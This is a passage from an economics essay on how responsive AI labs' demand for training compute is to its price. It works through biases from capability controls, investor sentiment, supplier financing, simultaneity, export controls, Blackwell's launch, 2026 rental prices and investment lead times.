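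The rise in spending after DeepSeek is weak evidence that demand is elastic, because spending was already rising fast. Meta's response was also surprisingly small. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 model used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. If Meta had treated this as a tenfold fall in the cost of training, an elasticity of 2 would have multiplied its training budget by ten, and an elasticity of 0.5 would have cut it by 68%. Instead, the midpoint of its forecast for all capital spending rose by 9%. Either Meta's elasticity was very close to 1, or the news lowered its expected training costs by much less than a factor of ten.

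Amodei's account supports the second explanation. He estimates that the cost of a given capability normally falls about 4x a year. V3 was somewhat weaker than American models from a year earlier, by a factor he generously sets at 2, so training it for an eighth of their cost would have been on trend. If the labs had already planned for that trend, DeepSeek surprised shareholders far more than compute buyers.

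DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases combined lower costs with new capabilities. V3 mainly showed that training could be more efficient. R1, released about a month later, got most of the public attention. It showed that companies other than OpenAI could build strong reasoning models, which made further spending on reinforcement learning look more worthwhile. A rise in spending after both releases could be a response to either the lower costs or the new capabilities.

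Amodei describes labs' response to efficiency gains in two ways. He says the gains typically lead companies to spend "more, not less" on training, which implies an elasticity above 1. He also says labs put the gains into smarter models "for the same huge cost" they had already planned, which implies an elasticity of exactly 1. DeepSeek is good evidence against a very low elasticity only if labs revised their expected costs, and it doesn't show which of Amodei's descriptions is right.

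### Why a capability index is a poor control

A regression of compute on price that controls for capability, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, would still give a biased estimate because training compute itself raises capability. When a lower price leads a lab to train a larger model, that model raises the index. Holding the index fixed then removes part of the response that the regression is supposed to measure.

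Let K be the index and n the part of it that comes from algorithms and data, so that K = κ ln C + n. If price, demand shifts and n vary independently, the estimated elasticity tends towards

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon\,\frac{V_n}{V_n + \kappa^2 V_D}$$

Here V<sub>n</sub> and V<sub>D</sub> are the variances of n and of the logarithm of the demand shift. If demand shifts move the index, through compute, as much as algorithms and data do, the estimate is half the true elasticity. The formula leaves out the fact that better algorithms also raise demand. Including this effect makes the formula longer, but the estimate is still too low. A regression without the index would overstate the elasticity and one with it could understate it, but the true elasticity need not be halfway between the two estimates.

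Measurement problems make the bias worse. Some of Epoch AI's compute estimates are derived from test scores, so a regression that controls for test scores would partly compare those estimates with their own inputs. The capability index has also risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, so it behaves much like a time trend. Labs also decide on training runs based on what they expect the next model to do, often using results that nobody outside the lab has seen.

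Using last year's index avoids the most direct feedback, but that index also depends on how cheap compute was in earlier years. A better control would measure only the improvement from algorithms, but estimating it requires compute figures that labs keep secret. Capability also complicates research on the use of finished models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses the period around DeepSeek's release to estimate how a model's price affects the number of tokens per request. A 1% lower price is associated with 0.12% more tokens in one version of the regression and 0.19% fewer in another. The paper attributes these results to users' tendency to take complex work to more capable models, which hides their response to price.

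### When cheap compute causes the breakthrough

Cheap compute helped produce some of the breakthroughs treated so far as errors to remove from the estimate. AlexNet depended on graphics cards that a university team could afford, and researchers could not have found the scaling laws without training many models. If a lower price leads to a discovery five years later, and the discovery raises demand, part of that increase is a delayed response to price.

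Demand growth from discoveries that cheaper compute made possible belongs in a long-run elasticity. Suppose a 1% price fall raises purchases by 1% within a year and, through such discoveries, by another 0.5% over the following five years. The short-run elasticity is 1 and the long-run elasticity is 1.5. If every demand shift since 2020 had been a delayed effect of cheaper compute, the entire growth ratio of 4.0 would be a long-run elasticity.

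Some evidence links algorithmic breakthroughs to compute. In a survey of past advances published by Epoch AI, researchers from the University of Chicago's XLab found that the largest algorithmic improvements had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found that the compute used to develop the resource-intensive ones doubled each year, but concluded that a cap on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. The two findings are compatible if a few major advances need large experiments and many smaller ones do not. Compute use for the resource-intensive innovations also grew faster than the price of compute fell, so developers must have been spending more on them.

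Neither study estimates how much later a breakthrough would have come if compute had stayed expensive, which is needed to calculate the long-run elasticity. Whether the short-run or long-run elasticity is appropriate depends on the question. The short-run elasticity applies to a lab deciding on its next run, because the lab takes existing discoveries as given. The long-run elasticity applies to a permanent tax on compute, which would affect research across the whole field and could have a growing effect for years as it delayed discoveries.

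### Moving the curve or changing its slope

A breakthrough can also change the elasticity. Suppose that each doubling of a training run halves the value of the next FLOP. A lab will then double its run when the price halves, so its elasticity is 1. If a breakthrough doubles the value of every FLOP, the lab doubles its run at the old price, but halving the price would still only double the run again, so the demand curve shifts while the elasticity stays at 1. If the breakthrough instead slows diminishing returns, so that each doubling cuts the value of the next FLOP by only 29%, halving the price makes the run four times as large, and the elasticity is 2.

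Reasoning models may have raised the elasticity in this way by giving labs a new use for compute whose returns had hardly begun to diminish. That effect would fade as reinforcement learning budgets grew. Useful agents could lower the elasticity in the short run. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so prices would have to rise a long way before customers cut back, and it calls their demand "relatively inelastic (for now)".

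The history of ordinary computers suggests such changes can last for decades. Spending on computing infrastructure grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then that share fell while computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that demand became less responsive to price as the market filled up, and that AI could avoid this by opening up new kinds of work. But the dot-com crash also reduced demand at any given price, which could produce the same pattern without a change in elasticity.

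To separate a shift in the demand curve from a change in its slope, researchers would need to measure how demand responds to a price change both before and after the breakthrough. Prices barely moved in the year after ChatGPT, and the large fall that came with Blackwell began within months of the first reasoning models.

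## How investor sentiment and the supply of capital bias the estimate

A lab pays for a training run up front, using money from customers of its earlier models, from investors or from lenders. How much it can raise, and on what terms, determines its compute budget. If money becomes easier to raise while chips are getting cheaper, the growth ratio counts the extra spending as a response to price.

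### Three kinds of budget

Let β be the percentage by which a lab's training budget rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper. Compute is the budget divided by the price, so the elasticity is

$$\varepsilon = 1 + \beta$$

If a lab spends a fixed sum on compute regardless of its price, β is zero and the elasticity is exactly 1. Halving the price doubles the compute the lab can buy, whether or not the extra compute is worth having.

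β is positive if investors give the lab more money when compute gets cheaper, perhaps because each dollar then buys a better model. If a 1% fall in price brings in 0.5% more money, the elasticity is 1.5. β can also be negative, because a lab that raises only enough money for a training run of a planned size needs less when chips get cheaper. If the lab never changes the planned size, its elasticity is zero.

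A budget can also grow because investors are excited about AI for reasons unrelated to the price of chips. A lower price would not bring such a lab any more money, so its elasticity is still 1, but its compute grows as fast as the enthusiasm. The table follows each kind of lab through a year in which price-performance improves 1.49x:

| Source of the budget | Growth in budget | Growth in compute | Growth ratio | True elasticity |
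|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum | 1.0x | 1.5x | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Investors who give 0.5% more for each 1% price fall | 1.2x | 1.8x | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Enthusiasm unrelated to price | 3.5x | 5.2x | 4.1 | 1.0 |

The last lab has almost the same growth ratio as real frontier labs since 2020. Its compute would have grown 3.5x even if chips had not improved, so we can't infer how it responds to price from its growth.

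Real budgets probably mix all three, so the elasticity depends on how much of the growth in spending cheaper compute caused.

Even with a fixed total budget, a lab's elasticity of demand for training compute may also differ from 1. Suppose that a lab spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on serving customers, and that customers' use of its models has an elasticity of 0.5. If the price of compute halves and the lab passes the saving on, the cost of serving customers falls to $2.8 billion. The lab can then spend $7.2 billion on research, which buys 2.4 times as much compute as before, so the elasticity for research compute is about 1.3.

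### What the labs earn and owe

Outside money mattered a great deal to both leading labs in 2025:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Total costs, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $34 billion |
| Annualised revenue, summer 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| Future commitments | $895 billion | $750 billion |

The OpenAI accounts come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on figures that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. Epoch AI derives Anthropic's 2025 costs from projections the company made near the end of the year, and attributes $4.1 billion of them to training. Revenue covered less than half of the costs at both companies. OpenAI's cloud computing bill alone, about $16 billion according to media reports that Epoch AI cites, exceeded its revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,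 has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing shows that its position changed in 2026. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and it spent only about $0.5 billion on equipment, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its compute bill was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

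That split gives a rough idea of what final training runs cost. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which leaves at most about $6.5 billion for research. If final runs took the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu found at other companies, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion in six months. Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to have limited the size of its runs.

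In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for convertible notes, a form of debt. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes the net loss largely to computing costs, but that cannot be right, because operating expenses exceeded revenue by only about half a billion dollars. The notes become more valuable as the company does, so a researcher who used net losses to measure Anthropic's dependence on outside money would find it most dependent when investors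 valued it most highly.

Outside capital matters more for Anthropic's purchase commitments. About $448 billion of them fall due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year, while its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments is not included in the $895 billion total for commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of its main infrastructure contracts by value. By contrast, Kahn reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave with little or no notice.

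These contracts also weaken the link between each year's price and each year's purchases. If a contract fixes the amount of compute, a later fall in the market price changes neither the quantity nor the bill. If it fixes the dollar amount, the lab gets proportionally more compute when the price falls. Either way, the compute a lab uses in 2028 may depend on prices and expectations from 2026, so a regression of compute on the current year's price would use the wrong price.

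### Whether investors respond to the price of compute

No study has measured β, but some evidence is relevant to its sign. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to expand compute in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before funding the next stage. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If investors fund compute in stages, cheaper compute would raise budgets after a delay, because it would improve the returns they check before funding the next stage.

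Some contracts work similarly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Cheaper compute would help release that money only if it led to more revenue.

Investors can also reward a lab for spending less. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. If investors want to see savings, a lab might respond to a price fall partly by cutting its compute bill, and β would be negative.

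Capital may not be the binding limit. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If so, how much the lab values another FLOP and how much compute its suppliers can deliver would matter more than investors' willingness to fund it.

### Why sentiment is hard to measure

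The obvious measures of investor enthusiasm all reflect the industry's real prospects too, so adding one to the regression would not control for enthusiasm alone.

Funding rounds are easy to observe, but they don't isolate investor sentiment. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026, but its annualised revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, so even a sceptical investor had reason to pay more. Labs also raise money because they plan to buy compute, so the planned purchases cause the funding rather than the other way round. Labs may also spend the money long after they raise it, and Anthropic has kept most of what it raised.

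Valuations change more often but are just as ambiguous. In a standard formula, a company that will earn a profit of F next year, growing at rate g forever, is worth

$$V = \frac{F}{r - g}$$

where r is the annual return that investors require. If r is 10% and g is 6%, the company is worth 25 times its profit. The multiple rises to 33 if investors expect growth of 7%, and also if they become keener and accept a return of 9%. The price of the shares is the same in both cases. Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion, more than 26 times its annualised revenue, could reflect either high expected growth or a low required return.

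Bond spreads are the extra interest a company pays compared with a government. They rise when lenders become nervous, but also when a company's business worsens or it borrows more. A boom in data-centre building could therefore widen spreads while purchases of compute are still rising. Spreads for large cloud companies also depend on their other businesses, which makes them a poor guide to how easily a lab can raise money.

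General interest rates come closest to a cause of changes in the supply of capital from outside the AI industry, although they respond to growth and investment across the economy. They also affect the price of compute itself. By Cottier and colleagues' figures, AI hardware loses about 32% of its value a year. Raising the interest rate from 5% to 9% therefore increases the annual cost of owning it from 37% to 41% of its value. This makes compute about 11% more expensive even if chip prices stay the same. Anyone who measured the price of compute only by chip prices would miss this increase and mistake the resulting fall in purchases for a loss of enthusiasm.

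Controlling for funding also biases the estimated elasticity toward 1. If the control were the training budget itself, the estimate would be exactly 1 for any lab in any period, because compute is the budget multiplied by price-performance. A less accurate measure of the budget has a weaker effect. Suppose the true elasticity is 1.5, enthusiasm is unrelated to price, and, at a given price, half of the variation in recorded funding reflects real changes in budgets while the rest is noise. The estimate would then be 1.25.

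### Exuberance or a reasoned response

Revenue growth justifies much of the labs' spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Their compute spending has grown no faster, at about 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. Anthropic earned 67 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. From the second quarter to the third, its compute spending rose by about $4 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so the extra revenue could have covered the whole increase in spending.

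The argument that investors are exuberant depends mainly on what happens in the future. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell back to about $1.70. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was hardly above the $65 billion rate it had reportedly reached by the end of July, although the company may calculate the two figures differently. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI finds that it takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion.

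The evidence supports the reasoned reading fairly well for the compute Anthropic has already bought in 2026. It is much weaker for OpenAI's spending in 2025 and for the purchases both labs have promised. Whether that spending exceeds the profit-maximising level is a separate question. The growth ratio is not an elasticity under either reading, because new customers shift the demand curve just as excited investors do.

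The two readings differ in how much of the shift cheaper compute might have caused. If labs pass lower costs on to customers, and customers respond strongly, some of the revenue growth is an indirect response to the price of compute. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth, equivalent to a price cut of roughly 3.4%. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* estimates an elasticity of 0.29, at which that cut would have raised use by about 1%. The elasticity estimate is preliminary and may miss customers who switched from a competitor, but it gives little reason to think lower prices caused much of the 47% rise in revenue.

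### When suppliers provide the money

Using a price series usually means assuming that the buyer pays the stated price in cash. That is less and less true of frontier labs, because some of their suppliers are also their investors or lenders. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and invest in it.

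Suppose a chip supplier pays $10 billion for shares in an AI lab that are worth $8 billion, on condition that the lab spends $10 billion on the supplier's chips. The stated price of the chips has not changed, but the lab has in effect received a 20% discount. If the shares were worth $10 billion, there was no discount. The effective price of compute therefore depends on what the lab is worth, and thus on investor sentiment, which the researcher is trying to keep separate from price.

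Loans from suppliers have a similar effect. Rijo reports that $42 billion of notes from Broadcom, which helps design and supply Google's AI chips, cover Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which accumulates instead of being due in cash. This makes compute cheaper only if Anthropic would pay a higher rate elsewhere. If it could otherwise borrow only at 12%, deferring a payment for five years on these terms would lower the payment's present value by 13%. If it could borrow at 7%, the same deferral would raise the present value by 10%.

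Another arrangement shifts risk as well as payment. Augment Pulse describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, led by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would cover part of the loss if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected. Anthropic's rent would then understate the full cost of the compute, because Broadcom would carry part of the risk that a chip owner normally carries.

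Hidden discounts that grow during a boom make demand look too elastic, because the actual price has fallen further than the recorded price. If such discounts went from nothing to 10% within a year, price-performance would improve 1.66x instead of 1.49x, and the growth ratio would drop from 4.0 to 3.2. A constant 10% discount would lower the price level but would not change the ratio.

### From boom to contraction

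The growth ratio could turn negative if investors withdrew. If training budgets halved in a year while chips kept improving 1.49x, compute would fall by about a quarter and the growth ratio would be −0.7. The lab in the earlier table whose budget follows enthusiasm would appear to have an elasticity of 4.1 in the boom and −0.7 in the contraction, although its true elasticity was 1 throughout.

The true elasticity could also change. In a boom, a lab that finds a good use for cheaper compute can raise money to buy more of it. In a contraction, lenders may refuse to lend at any reasonable interest rate, which leaves the lab with a fixed budget and an elasticity close to 1. A lab that fears running out of cash might keep part of the money it saves when prices fall, which would push the elasticity below 1. The change would probably be larger at OpenAI, if its recent losses have continued, than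 at Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

Existing contracts would also dampen the response. Suppose a lab has contracted for 80 units of compute but, after a slump, would choose only 60 at the old price. If the market price then halves and the lab's elasticity is 1, it wants 120 units and buys 40 more. The rise from 80 to 120 gives a measured elasticity of about 0.6. If the true elasticity were 0.4, the lab would want only 79 units and buy nothing, so its measured elasticity would be zero.

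Some compute contracts are easier to cancel than others. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a deal that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium. In a downturn, the lab would have good reason to drop expensive, flexible compute like this first and keep the cheaper capacity that it cannot cancel. The average price it paid would then fall as it bought less, so its demand curve would appear to slope upwards.

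## Price differences and shocks that could reveal the response

A surge in demand raises both the price and the quantity, so demand can appear to slope upwards for a whole market as well as for one lab. Economists call this problem simultaneity. It can make the elasticity for training compute look too low or too high, depending on the time span.

Over a few months, the supply of AI chips is nearly fixed, so rents rise when labs want more compute. Price and quantity go up together, which hides any tendency of labs to buy less at a higher price. Suppose that a 1% higher price raises supply by σ%, and that demand and supply also shift independently, with variances V<sub>D</sub> and V<sub>S</sub> in logarithms. The estimated elasticity then tends towards

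$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon V_S - \sigma V_D}{V_S + V_D}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the true elasticity and the supply elasticity, σ, with its sign reversed. If the true elasticity is 1, σ is 0.5 and V<sub>D</sub> is three times V<sub>S</sub>, the estimate is about −0.1, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that price has little effect on demand.

Over several years, the bias can go the other way. Chipmakers put more money into new designs and factories when they expect large sales, so strong expected demand helps to make compute cheaper. Let φ be the percentage by which price-performance improves for each 1% of extra expected demand, and V<sub>Z</sub> the variance of chip progress from other causes. If suppliers can meet all demand at the resulting price, the estimate tends towards

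$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon + \frac{\varphi V_D}{\varphi^2 V_D + V_Z}$$

With φ at 0.25 and V<sub>D</sub> four times V<sub>Z</sub>, a true elasticity of 1 looks like 1.8.

### What a usable price change needs

To avoid both biases, researchers need an instrument, which is something that changes the price labs pay for compute and affects their demand in no other way. They can then divide the change in compute it causes by the change in price it causes. For example, suppose a factory fire raises the price by 20% for the labs that depend on that factory, and these labs use 15% less compute than they otherwise would. The elasticity is then ln(1/0.85)/ln(1.2), or about 0.9.

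The labs must also be able to buy as much as they want at the new price. If the fire leaves a supplier with too few chips to fill its orders, the quantity the labs buy reflects how the supplier rationed its chips, not how many the labs wanted.

### Buyers who pay different prices

In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. If price were the only difference between Google and a lab that buys from Nvidia, Google would use 1.6 times as much compute at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.4 times as much at an elasticity of 2. Those predictions differ enough to test, but the price gap is partly an accounting effect.

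The TPU's price is its cost to Google, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If the H100 were priced at Cottier and colleagues' estimate of its manufacturing cost, it would score about 4.9 on Epoch AI's scale instead of 1.0, fairly close to the TPU's 5.9. Nvidia's profit margin therefore accounts for most of the gap between the H100 and the TPU. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which makes it easier to see how much income Google gives up by keeping a chip for itself.

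Google also has a large advertising business to pay for research. If it expected to need a lot of computing power, it had more reason to design its own chips, so its low price may be partly a result of its high demand.

Bulk discounts create a similar problem. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX was charging smaller renters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips $15 to $15.50 an hour until November 2026, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12. Comparing a customer that rents 100 chips at $15.25 with one that rents 10,000 at $11 would give an elasticity of 14. The large customer pays less because it buys more, so this figure would not measure how price affects demand.

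### Export controls and Chinese labs

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls are a promising instrument because the government imposed them for national security reasons, so their timing did not depend on how much compute Chinese labs wanted.

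The first round of export controls barely changed the price of a FLOP, because Nvidia responded with the H800, which matches the H100's peak speed. The later H20 was a much larger shock, because it gives only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. If Chinese labs had no alternative, the price of chip performance roughly tripled for them. They should have cut their compute by 43% at an elasticity of 0.5, 68% at 1 and 90% at 2, compared with what they would otherwise have used.

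But Chinese labs had alternatives. For example, Denain and Wu assume that an H800 rents for about as much as an H100 did in 2025. Labs could also rent restricted chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training and will use Chinese ones, at a higher cost, when Western chips are hard to get. The price increase for a typical lab could have been anywhere from close to nothing to threefold.

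Evidence on how much less compute Chinese labs used is also thin. AgentWiki's *Chinese Training Compute (End 2025) vs US Training Compute (Mid-2023)*, a second-hand summary of an analysis by the newsletter Exponential View, puts Chinese labs about two and a half years behind American ones in training compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, that lag amounts to a gap of about 56-fold. If a threefold price difference had caused the whole gap, the elasticity would be about 3.5.

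This figure is almost certainly too high, because Chinese labs also have less money. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan attributes the compute shortage of Chinese labs, particularly startups, to both export controls and limited capital. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If demand is proportional to revenue, this leaves a 5.6-fold gap for price to explain, and the elasticity falls to 1.5. But if Chinese labs paid only 50% more for compute, the elasticity rises to 4.2. The comparison can't give even a rough estimate without better data on what these labs paid.

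Comparing Chinese labs before and after the controls would avoid some of these problems, since access to capital varies less from year to year for these labs than it does between countries. However, the available sales data mostly show what the rules allowed. Spending on the H20 rose from $1.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $4.4 billion a year later, then fell to $0.2 billion by the third quarter of 2025, after the US government began requiring licences for it. The price in Epoch AI's data stayed the same throughout.

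Later rules limit quantity directly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. It also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. When that limit binds, Chinese purchases depend on American sales, so even perfect shipping data would not reveal how Chinese labs respond to price.

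Chinese firms also adapted by finding ways to get more out of less compute, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT). If scarce compute led to better algorithms, those improvements are part of the long-run response to price. But Chinese labs could also learn from stronger American models, and a researcher would need to account for this when comparing the results with an American tax on compute.

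### A rule that may free up chips for American labs

The newest export rule could be more useful for studying American labs. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre serving Chinese companies above a certain scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these could complete a run of about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three months, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 used. To train a larger model this way, a Chinese lab would have to exceed the threshold or take longer.

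If the rule drives Chinese renters out of data centres in Southeast Asia, the owners will have more capacity to rent to others. Parekh reports that SemiAnalysis expects chips to be redirected to the United States. American labs would then face lower rents for a reason unrelated to their own demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives security as the rule's purpose. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

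The remote access rule is hard to use as a shock for several reasons. Buyers and sellers could anticipate it, because the House had already passed a bill on remote access, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The Information also published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* before the rule's release. The rent for Nvidia's B300 had been falling since mid-October. Supply was also expected to grow regardless of the rule, as JPMorgan forecast that chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

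The rule could also change how much compute American labs want. If Chinese competitors fall behind, American labs may train larger models because they expect more customers, or smaller ones because they feel less pressure. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, so most of the effect on rents may not appear until after February 2027. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, so these requirements matter less for American labs.

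### The arrival of Blackwell

When Nvidia's GB200 went on sale in the last quarter of 2024, it offered 1.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100. This was a large cut in the price of compute, but it reached nearly every frontier lab, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. It also came soon after the first reasoning models, and buyers knew about the chip in advance.

Google is the lab least exposed to Nvidia's prices because it trains on its own chips. If Google's price of compute had stayed the same, labs using Nvidia chips should have expanded their training compute 1.4x relative to Google at an elasticity of 0.5, and 3.7x at an elasticity of 2. But Google's TPU v6e first appears in Epoch AI's sales data one quarter before the GB200, so Google's price probably fell around the same time.

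Even without this coincidence, public data would be too imprecise. The comparison needs four estimates of training compute, one before and one after Blackwell for each lab. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, and the errors are independent, the elasticity has a standard error of about 2.1. An estimated elasticity of 1 would then be compatible with almost any plausible value. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 70 independent comparisons of this kind.

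A delay in deliveries would be a better instrument than the launch. If a manufacturing fault held up Blackwell chips for some labs and not others, the affected labs would face a higher price for a few months through no choice of their own. Nvidia's decisions about which customers to supply first are less useful, since Nvidia has reason to favour the customers that want the most.

### Rental prices in 2026

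The price of renting a chip swung far more in 2026 than the price of buying one. The sharpest rise came in the spring, when Tunguz (2026) found that the price of a B200 on the Ornn index had gone from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in about six weeks. A summer dip shows up in prices from the prediction market Kalshi, which Flight (2026) discusses in *Elastic Expectations*, a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities. Here are some of the movements:

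| Chip and price | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, Ornn index | early March to late April | +114% | Tunguz |
| H100, implied by Kalshi prices | May peak to June low | −41% | Flight |
| B300, Ornn index | mid-October to late November | −24% | Parekh |
| H200, Ornn index | early to late November | −16% | Parekh |

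Demand seems to have caused many of these large price changes. The number of B200s can't have grown much in response to a six-week surge. If supply was fixed, the total quantity rented did not change, and a regression of quantity on price would give an elasticity of zero whatever the true value. To cause the 114% rise, demand at a given price would have had to grow 1.5x if the elasticity is 0.5, and 4.6x if it is 2.

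Falling rents can mislead too. In November, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which then offered them to other tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. A lab that gives up chips while rents are falling may be replacing them with newer ones, and its total compute may still be growing, so the decision doesn't show that it wants less compute at a lower price.

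The measures also disagree. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53. In late November, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that chip rents had risen that month, while the Ornn index showed H200 and B200 prices falling. The two could be measuring different chips, contracts or dates, but the choice between them could reverse the sign of a researcher's estimate.

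Some indices are also designed to filter out the sudden price movements that a study would look for. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* rejects any input that jumps implausibly far in one step, and temporarily carries forward the last accepted price when a source misses an hour. These rules make the index more reliable from day to day, but they may obscure when a real shock happened.

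### Tariffs and memory chips

One advantage of a tariff on AI hardware over a swing in rents is that a government sets it. But its effect on the price of compute would be small. AI chips make up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a training run, so a 25% tariff on them, if fully passed on, would raise that cost by 11%. A lab with an elasticity of 1 would then use 10% less compute. Public estimates of training compute are much too inaccurate to reveal such a change. A lab could also avoid the tariff by training in another country, or persuade the government to exempt it.

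The 2026 rise in memory prices, which held back some new clusters, is also a weak instrument. AI servers need a lot of memory, so demand for AI is probably one reason the price rose. A shortage caused by something unrelated to AI demand, such as an accident at a memory factory, would be more useful. Even then, if memory were a tenth of the cost of a cluster, its price would have to double to raise the total cost by 10%.

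### Why the response takes time

Even a perfect instrument would give different answers after three months and after three years. A lab with fixed contracts can't easily change its total compute within a quarter, although it can move chips between experiments and final runs. Renting more chips is fairly quick at a small scale, but larger expansions require new data centres and eventually new chip factories. Epoch AI estimates how the delay grows with the size of the investment:

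| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Epoch AI argues that the delays will slow the growth of labs' total compute, pushing a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch expected training runs to keep growing 5x a year for another year or two, because labs could devote a larger share of their chips to them. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years, so a lab willing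 to pay can shorten the wait.

A simple model shows what delays do to the estimate. Suppose a lab closes a fraction λ of the gap between its current and desired compute each year. If the long-run elasticity is ε, the measured response h years after a permanent price change is

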